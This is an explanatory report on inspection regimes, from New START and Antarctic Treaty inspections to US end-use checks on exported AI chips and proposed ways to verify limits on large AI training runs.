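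In 2023 the United States responded in kind by withholding its six-monthly data and most notifications from Russia and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. This denied Russia the benefits of a treaty it was not honouring, but did not bring the inspections back. Reciprocity works as a threat only while both sides want to keep their access, and by 2023 Russia seemed to value keeping Americans out more than getting its own inspectors into American bases.

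New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer would not have restored inspections. Donald Trump never formally accepted it. Hours after the treaty expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). His administration wants China to take part, but Beijing refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

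Later that month the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, 2026). Neither country can count the other's warheads to check this. Satellites can still show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each side may load hundreds more warheads for fear that the other is doing so.

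In August a source told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that the two countries were not discussing the matter and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

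## Antarctica and the deep seabed: inspection where no state is the accepted owner

The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors at home for decades, but in 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty, which opened all its Antarctic stations to them. The treaty reserves the area south of 60° south for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Soldiers may still support scientific research there. Twelve countries signed the treaty in Washington, and it took effect in June 1961.

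Seven of the Antarctic Treaty's twelve original signatories claimed part of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. Article IV leaves every claim, and every refusal to recognise one, as it stood in 1959, without deciding who was right. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim, and nothing a state does in Antarctica strengthens or weakens an existing one.

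### What the treaty lets inspectors do

Only "consultative parties" may inspect, which are the original twelve members and later members that carry out substantial research in Antarctica. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (UK Foreign Office, 1961) lets each of them name its own citizens as observers, with "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". These observers are inspectors in the usual sense, since they enter stations and check what they find against the treaty.

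Inspectors may examine all stations and their equipment. They may also examine ships and aircraft, but only where these load or unload cargo or people. A consultative party may also inspect from the air. Each state must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it sends, which gives inspectors a declaration to check.

A government using Article VII sends the names of its inspectors to the other consultative parties, and the treaty gives those parties no right to object. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, must get the state being inspected to accept each inspector.

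Article VIII gives only the inspectors' own state jurisdiction over them while they do their work in Antarctica. Any other rule would have raised the question of who owns the territory, which the treaty avoids. For example, if an inspector broke something at a Chinese station in the area New Zealand claims, a New Zealand court could not try him without treating the place as New Zealand territory. The article covers only inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staff. For everyone else in Antarctica, states keep their conflicting positions on jurisdiction and promise to consult if a dispute arises.

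Inspection in Antarctica therefore still rests on the consent of the state that runs the station, which it gave by joining the treaty. A state that claims the territory has no say. In 2020, American inspectors visited three stations in the area New Zealand claims without telling New Zealand they were coming, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a CSIS article by William Muntean, who led the team.

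Existing consultative parties control who else gets the right to inspect. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked for consultative status at the treaty's annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that the 29 states that already had this status could not reach consensus on any of the three requests.

### Sixty inspections in sixty years

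New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, of two American stations. The United States followed a year later with several sites, two of them Soviet. Washington wanted practice for future arms control, and its chief negotiator had told the Senate that Antarctica would provide experience of international inspection. The secretary of state reminded the first American team that every country there had been friendly. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) credits the treaty with helping to make possible later inspections of missiles and chemical plants. The treaty was an important precedent, but Moscow didn't admit inspectors to its missile bases for another quarter of a century, so the experience in Antarctica can't have been decisive.

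By February 2020, states had carried out 60 inspections in Antarctica, or about one a year. One inspection can cover many sites. Britain had made only eight inspections but visited 138 sites, more than any other country. The United States had made the most inspections, although sources disagree on the number. CSIS counted 17 by early 2024, while Polar Journal called the US inspection in January 2026 the 16th.

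Claimant states mostly inspect the part of the continent they claim. All six Argentine inspections, all six Chilean inspections and six of Britain's eight were in their own claims. These states know the areas and have ships nearby, and they probably want to see what foreigners are doing on territory they consider their own. Australia has inspected more widely. China had made two inspections by 2024, and Russia made two jointly with the United States in 2012.

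Antarctic inspections have no common budget. A state that wants to inspect has to supply the people, ships and aircraft, and that keeps many away. France said in the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States' *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) that air tickets are a small part of the cost, and that a country without its own polar transport may find it hard to go at all. Qualified officials also struggle to find the time. Several governments recommended joint inspections to share the expense, and Germany suggested charging tourists a fee to pay for inspecting the ships and sites they use.

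An international team could spread the cost of inspections, but when the United States negotiated the Antarctic Treaty, it insisted on each state's right to inspect alone because it had found inspecting alongside other countries difficult during the Korean War. The environmental protocol that members added in 1991 also lets the consultative meeting appoint its own observers, according to the text in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 14*. France pointed out in 2017 that the meeting had never done so.

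Coverage is uneven because states choose which stations to inspect. In the southern summer of 2019–20, Australian and American teams both inspected South Korea's Jang Bogo station and the Chinese base under construction on Inexpressible Island. The 2017 report listed more than two dozen stations and camps with no known inspections. Most were small or seasonal, and Australia argued that scarce resources should go to the large stations first. But the list also included Progress, a year-round Russian station. A joint American and Russian team had inspected Chinese and Indian stations in the same area in 2012.

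Some Antarctic stations go decades between inspections. The Australian Antarctic Program says that when its inspectors reached Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2020, no one had inspected it on the ground since 1983. In December 2023 they went to France's Dumont d'Urville station, last inspected in 1995.

### Thirty-six hours' notice

The American inspection of 2020 shows how the right works in practice. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the inspectors' names but not their destinations. The team contacted the three chosen stations about 36 hours before it reached the first. The treaty does not require a warning, but inspectors give one as a courtesy and because arriving unexpectedly in Antarctica can be dangerous. Press and McGee say most inspected stations now get notice.

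The inspectors came from the State Department, the Coast Guard and two science agencies. They had studied the stations' published reports beforehand, and all three stations let them see everything. They found no weapons, explosives or military equipment. Italy and South Korea had military personnel at their stations, which the treaty allows for peaceful work. The Americans also had a practical interest in the runway Italy was building, which could take flights unable to land at the main American base, and in how likely the new stations were to need American help in an emergency.

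In January 2026 the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, in East Antarctica. Five Americans spent more than three hours at Russia's Progress station, according to the Russian news agency TASS. They arrived by helicopter from Davis, an Australian station, and flew on to India's Bharati afterward. At Progress they looked at laboratories, the radio room, living quarters, and the power and waste systems. The Russian institute that runs the station called the visit friendly and said it had confirmed that the station met international requirements. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired about a week later, and neither country had inspected the other under it since 2020.

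Russia can open a polar station to inspectors more easily than a missile base, because there is much less in it to hide. For the same reason, inspecting the station can give only limited reassurance about anything outside Antarctica.

### What inspectors found, and what happened next

Inspectors have mostly found environmental problems. A joint team that toured the Antarctic Peninsula in 2005 was particularly worried about fuel, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Antarctic Peninsula under the microscope*. Some stations had tanks in poor repair with nothing around them to catch a leak, and staff sometimes had to transfer fuel five times between the supply ship and the generators.

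The American report of 2020 found no violations of the rules on peaceful use, the treaty's main purpose. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reached the same conclusion about all six places its team visited that summer. These results are good evidence that nobody keeps missiles or combat troops at the inspected stations, since a team with full access would probably notice them and 36 hours is little time to remove them.

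Antarctic Treaty inspections provide weaker evidence about equipment that has both civilian and military uses. A satellite ground station can serve climate research and also help a navy. An inspector can photograph the antenna and ask what it is for, but a visit of a few hours will not show who uses the data. Some academics and think tanks argue that the inspections cannot detect this kind of use. CSIS recommends that the United States pay more attention to telescopes, communications and satellite equipment, and that states visit key sites to compare the equipment there with what the operators have reported.

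That comparison is often impossible because the reports are missing. Only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before 2023. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any state reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. In Hiroshima, the parties adopted a resolution recommending that governments redouble their efforts to use the reporting system.

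The treaty provides no penalty if inspectors find a problem. Their report goes to the consultative parties. States in dispute must consult each other, and the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if every party to the dispute agrees. According to the 2017 report, Argentina, Spain and the United States consider inspectors' recommendations non-binding. Argentina added that they express only the inspecting state's opinion, and the United States noted that a station's operator may disagree with them. Most governments that answered wanted some way of following up, and France and Britain suggested that an inspected state report back after two or three years. Norway thought a formal review might suit actual breaches of the treaty better than mere advice.

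A finding can still have an effect. The American team of 2020 "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final environmental evaluation required for its new station, and China completed it in October 2021. The inspection may have sped this up, though China owed the document anyway. Publishing the reports lets other governments press the same point, and the parties publicly welcomed the American report in 2026. Such pressure works better for a late document or a leaking tank than it would for a secret military project.

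### Fishing ships in the Southern Ocean

The Antarctic Treaty does not affect states' rights on the high seas, and its inspectors can board ships only where they load or unload. Fishing vessels at sea come under a separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), created by a 1980 convention. Here too, inspection depends on the flag state's consent.

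CCAMLR separates science from enforcement. A scientific observer from one member sails on another member's ship under an arrangement between the two governments. The observer records the catch, measures fish and counts seabirds caught on the hooks. Unless the governments agree otherwise, the sending state pays for the observer's salary and equipment, and the ship provides a bunk and meals. Tuna observers in the eastern Pacific don't need a bilateral arrangement, since a shared programme supplies many of them.

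CCAMLR's inspectors board fishing vessels to check licences, nets and catches. Like inspectors on land, they are citizens of the member that appoints them and answer only to that state's courts. A ship flying a member's flag has to let them aboard because its government accepted the scheme in advance. But the inspectors can only report a violation, and the flag state decides whether to prosecute.

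A dispute over the Russian ship *Palmer* showed how far a flag state can protect its ships. In January 2020 a New Zealand air force patrol photographed the *Palmer* in waters that CCAMLR had closed to fishing. Russia denied that the ship had been there, citing position data that put it elsewhere. New Zealand wanted CCAMLR to add the *Palmer* to its list of illegal fishing vessels, which would have made it harder for the ship to fish or land its catch. CCAMLR decides by consensus, so Russia was able to block the listing. A listing based on an inspector's report would have needed the same consensus.

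### Inspectors for mines that do not exist yet

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may claim any of the deep seabed beyond the waters and continental shelves that states control, and the minerals there are the "common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, manages them for the convention's members. Interest centres on nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese and lie four kilometres or more down in the Pacific. A company that wants them needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority.

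The convention gives the Authority its own right to inspect. Article 153 lets it inspect all installations used for mining in the area, and Article 162 requires its 36-member council to set up a system for directing a staff of inspectors. Exploration contracts already require companies to let the Authority's inspectors on board. Under the Authority's system, a company needs a contract before it can start commercial mining, and the members are still negotiating the rules.

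The draft rules that the Authority published in 2019 would let inspectors board ships, enter installations, copy records, question staff, take samples and test machinery. The Authority would normally give reasonable notice, but could skip it in urgent cases. If inspectors thought the work endangered people or threatened to harm the sea, they could order the company to stop for a set period. Few inspectors under other treaties have this power. The draft also requires devices that record the positions of ships and of the collecting machines on the seabed. An inspector on deck cannot see those machines and would depend on the company's own cameras and sensors for much other information.

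Members have since argued over who should direct the inspectors. Some want a new compliance committee, but the convention already requires the Authority's technical commission to advise the council on the inspectors. The sponsoring state and the flag state must also supervise the same ship, so negotiators have to settle whose instructions prevail.

Funding is another difficulty. Under a 1994 agreement, members' dues cover the Authority's running costs until it earns enough from other sources, and its institutions are supposed to grow only as the work requires. A full inspectorate would need ships and specialists before mining produced any royalties. If companies funded it through a fee to the Authority, members would not have to pay, but the Authority would then depend on the industry for its inspectors' wages as well as its royalties.

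The United States never joined the convention. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, and its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets NOAA, its ocean agency, license companies to mine there. The act expressly claims no sovereignty over the seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing. Days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine nodules in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the firm hold exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

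The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may license mining there on its own. In July 2025 the council asked the technical commission to examine whether any contractors had broken their obligations. The convention tells its members not to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules, which could make the metal harder to sell in those countries. The convention does not bind the United States, which has not accepted it, though many governments argue that the ban on private claims has become part of general international law.

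Mining under an American permit would have some supervision. The 1980 law requires companies to carry federal observers whenever NOAA asks, and the observers must report suspected breaches to NOAA, which issues the permits. The law also requires the mining ships to be registered in the United States, so an inspector from the Authority would need the US government's permission to board, and that government does not accept the Authority's right to regulate the mine.

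## Checks on exported AI chips: inspection by one state with another's permission

The United States needs other governments' permission to inspect American AI chips abroad. Its export rules require a licence to send the most advanced chips to China and some other countries, but a buyer elsewhere can resell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, therefore visits foreign buyers to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Most of these visits, called end-use checks, are for goods other than AI chips, but they are the only kind of international on-site check that already covers AI hardware.

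No treaty gives US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officers a right to enter a foreign company's premises, so an end-use check needs the consent of both the company and the host government. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes these checks as a way to decide whether a foreign company is a reliable recipient of American goods.

### From shipping records to a warehouse

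BIS can check a buyer before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) divides the process into five steps. First, a specialist searches shipping and licence records for risky sales. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government. The officer goes to the goods' final destination and collects evidence. The specialist then records the result, and a supervisor confirms the rating. Finally, if the buyer failed, the specialist puts it on a watch list and may open an investigation.

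An "unfavourable" rating means the officer found signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused or had no office at its stated address. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

The auditors found the work haphazard. One specialist looked for suspicious sales from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. For seven of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, BIS could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report.

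### Eleven officers for the whole world

In those two years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 officers stationed in ten places abroad, and two agents based in the United States travelled to countries those officers did not cover. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for the fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. A bill summarised by Congress.wiki (2025) put the number of these officers at 11 that year, which works out at nearly three checks a week each. The bill would raise the number to at least 20.

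BIS checks less than 1 per cent of the items the United States exports. It considers this comparison unfair because most exports are outside its control or, like farm products, pose little risk. That objection is reasonable, but BIS also refused the auditors' request to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that a target would push officers to rush.

American taxpayers pay for the visits, at no charge to the buyer. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. BIS also borrows staff from the government's trade promotion agency for some checks. In a report on firearms exports, GAO warned that these staff may have conflicting duties, because they check the customers of the companies they normally help.

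### China's permission and the price of refusing

Under a 2004 understanding between the United States and China, American officers must arrange visits to Chinese buyers through China's Ministry of Commerce, which sends its own officials along. The ministry can delay a check by not agreeing to a date, without formally refusing it.

In October 2022 BIS set two deadlines for these checks. If BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it starts the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List.

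The first list mainly adds paperwork. Suppliers must get a written statement from a listed buyer before sending it goods that need no licence, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Entity List is much more restrictive because suppliers need a licence, which BIS often refuses.

BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day, including the memory chip maker YMTC, and removed nine others. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) points out that a buyer can face restrictions even if only its government blocked the visit. This is hard on a company that is willing to be inspected. But BIS cannot penalise a Chinese ministry directly, and a company about to lose its suppliers has a strong reason to complain to that ministry.

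The next month, Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that listed Chinese firms were contacting American officials to ask for checks. By early December Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at the ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Later that month BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

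The end of China's Covid lockdowns may also explain the better cooperation. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that Matthew Axelrod, BIS's head of enforcement, dated the improvement from then. However, Estevez had noticed the change by 7 December 2022, the day China dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The threat of listing probably started the improvement, and reopening then made visits easier. Nearly all the evidence comes from American officials who wanted their policy to look successful, so figures for the visits requested and refused each year would be more convincing.

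BIS has also used the penalty unevenly. After the 94 unverified checks in the audit, it put only eight of the parties on the Unverified List. Listing was optional, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 other cases. One of these companies had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. Listing also does little to a front company set up to buy a single shipment, since its owners can start another company.

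China's cooperation could soon matter more for checks on AI chips. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. If BIS wants to inspect those chips after delivery, it will again need the ministry to arrange the visit.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager at its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and the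 defendants had many of them sent on to China. In August 2025 the defendants allegedly showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas, and later used some of them in a Commerce Department inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang was still a fugitive, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes.

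If the allegations are true, inspectors who rely on equipment counts can find the right number of servers without confirming that these are the servers the exporter sold.

### Private auditors and serial numbers

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for ways to check more chips without hiring many more officials. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, which they think would still not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checks, though no accreditation system exists yet.

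Before a visit, the data centre's owner would send the auditor a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. The auditor would compare a random sample of chips with the list, confirm who the company's representatives were and test whether the equipment worked. For a stronger check, the auditor could verify a running chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it.

A small sample can be enough. If 5 per cent of the listed chips in a big data centre were missing, checking 59 serial numbers at random would give about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one missing chip. But the auditor needs a reliable list to sample from. BIS knows what exporters shipped, though most buyers do not have to keep an inventory for it. The exceptions are data centres that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

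Avellar and Grunewald would save physical visits for high-risk sales because they take a lot of labour. A live video tour, in which an employee carries the camera and the auditor chooses where to go, takes less. They consider video less reliable, since software can now produce convincing false footage.

BIS could also pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Removing a few extra chips would cause little disruption because data centres already replace broken ones. Staff at one American computing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 chips a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

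If BIS made an audit a condition of export, the exporter or buyer would presumably pay for it. An auditor might then be lenient to win the next contract, as a tuna observer's employer might, although the threat of losing its accreditation would discourage this. Private auditors would still need the host government's permission, and a government that keeps American officials out of its data centres may not welcome a private firm that reports to them.

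### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help to show where it is without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far off or the message may have taken a long route. The method therefore works best with many servers close to the places BIS worries about.

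Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. A basic prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100 chip. They rate the method as highly effective, based on their own judgement rather than testing. The method can't locate a chip that is still in a box, and a capable adversary could interfere with the timing or take over a server.

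Nvidia is developing optional software of this kind for its customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location checking for exported advanced chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

Buyers may object to equipment that reports to a foreign company or government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Timing a chip's reply does not require access to the customer's data, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer about what else the software does. The host government would no longer have to approve each check, though it could still ban the chips or block the messages.

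### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have a strong reason to accept American conditions, because they want large numbers of chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes a preliminary deal that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American firms operating there. Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN was to receive an initial 18,000.

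Chavez expected the licences for both countries to exclude Chinese technology and staff, require logs and audits, and give the United States a right of inspection. In October 2025 the two governments were still negotiating the details for the largest Emirati project. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since reported that it concluded agreements with both states "under strong security conditions". It did not list the conditions, so it is unclear how much notice American inspectors must give or what happens if a host turns them away.

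More is known about a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, although its text is also secret. The two companies promised to obey American export law and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft also runs the cloud service inside G42's buildings, so an American company is always present.

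Such arrangements could reach well beyond the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The US government can demand records from these companies without sending an officer abroad, so data centres in a host country may be subject to a foreign government's authority.

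### Where a chip is and what it computes

An end-use check can show where chips are on the day of the visit, and location software can check where they are between visits, but neither shows what the chips compute. An officer might find every listed chip in a Malaysian data centre while a company in another country rents them over the internet. As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, American export rules did not directly regulate such remote access, though BIS could restrict it as a condition of a chip licence. To enforce that condition, BIS would need evidence of who used the chips and for what, which a list of serial numbers does not provide.

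## What inspectors would check in a large AI training run

No treaty limits AI training, so most methods for checking a training run exist only in research papers. To see how they would work, suppose a group of states agrees that nobody may train a model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to check them. Four set an outright limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a milder agreement in which the United States and China could train models of any size, but would declare each large run in advance and let the other side monitor it.

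To confirm that a state is keeping the limit, inspectors need to check four things: that it has declared all its large clusters of AI chips, that the declared chips are really there, that they did the work the state says they did and nothing else, and that none of that work was a training run above the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research institute RAND, gives a similar breakdown.

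### How long a forbidden run would take

The time a run needs depends on how many chips work on it:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves half of that in practice, 100,000 chips do 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Sixteen chips would need about 1,980 years. The second column shows how much the answer changes under the strictest limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

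| Chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 23 days |
| 16 | 1,980 years | 4 years |

Inspectors can ignore a university with a few dozen chips under the higher limit, but a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the lower limit in less than a month. The proposal with the lower limit also calls for monitoring clusters of about 16 H100 chips or more, and training runs of at least 10²² FLOP, which 16 of these chips would reach in about two weeks.

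Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a large run could be split across several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such centres would have as many chips as the biggest cluster in the table, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites even under a high limit.

### Looking for undeclared clusters

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect satellites to detect most sites above 10 megawatts and to perform poorly below that. Their threshold is based on a single public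 study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre uses power steadily around the clock, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and a load of 100 kilowatts can't be distinguished from those of millions of ordinary business customers. All these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A hidden cluster of that size could finish the forbidden run in four months.

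Tracking chips may be easier than searching for secret data centres, and Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing the chips. Inspectors at those few factories could record every new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

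Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Nothing suggests that those chips are in one place, but a tenth of them would be enough for the 116-day run.

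### Counting the declared chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start checking declared sites almost immediately. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any chips are later removed. They could also seal server cabinets, as the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. A capable state might defeat a seal, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that sets out a complete design, uses seals only to supplement guards, cameras and random inspections.

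The sampling rule from nuclear safeguards, n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), gives the number of chips to check, where N is the number declared, d is the number of fakes and b is the accepted chance of finding none of them. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and has replaced 1,000 of them with fakes. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, inspectors need to check 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)), or about 300 chips. If the operator replaced only 100, they need to check about 2,950. At five minutes a chip, one inspector would need 25 hours to check 300 chips and almost 250 hours to check 2,950.

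Detecting a smaller theft may not be worth the extra work for inspectors, since even 1,000 missing chips would take 32 years to complete the forbidden run. A state could instead take a few chips from each of many sites, but inspectors would have a chance of catching it at every site. If ten such data centres had each lost 100 chips, 300 checks at each site would again give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

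Checking serial numbers might not expose replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case, so inspectors would also have to run a test on some of the chips.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Chips that are present and genuine can still be doing forbidden work. The main way to verify how chips are used is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and when. Inspectors confirm as many of the entries as they can, then assess whether the unconfirmed time would have been enough for a violation.

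A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed above, the forbidden run needs about 278 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 700 million of those hours, the remaining 176 million are too few for the run. But a secret run might use its chips more efficiently than the declared work does. At the chips' full theoretical speed, it would need only 139 million hours, which would fit within the unconfirmed time. Baker and colleagues therefore list how to estimate the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved problem. Inspectors also have to do this calculation for the whole country, because unconfirmed hours at different sites add up.

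Inspectors could first compare the register with power meters. If the register shows idle chips while the building draws full power, something is wrong. Power readings are much less useful for distinguishing kinds of work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a climate simulation can look like AI training on a power meter, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it in those tests.

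Another method restricts what the chips can do, so that inspectors have less to check. Training requires very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, while a chatbot only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run chatbots for customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code. However, training methods that need less communication are improving, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents.

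### Recording the traffic and rerunning the work

A more ambitious design records everything that enters or leaves a cluster without showing it to the inspectors. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can recover the data from its hash.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It would compute hashes of the passing traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stored the traffic. The inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers could examine it without anyone seeing it. An operator that had altered or deleted the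 data would fail the check.

The number of checks needed does not grow with the amount of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device should make it very hard to get the result of a secret job out unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running. Guards and sensors would have to make sure that no other cable or radio link left the building.

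Inspectors could test the declared training by repeating parts of it. The operator would regularly save a copy of the model during the run, along with a record of the training data used between copies. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies, start from the first and repeat the steps on other chips. If the result matched the second copy, that part of the run happened as declared. Repeating 1 per cent of the 116-day run would occupy 1,000 chips for 116 days, so the checking cluster could be much smaller than the training cluster.

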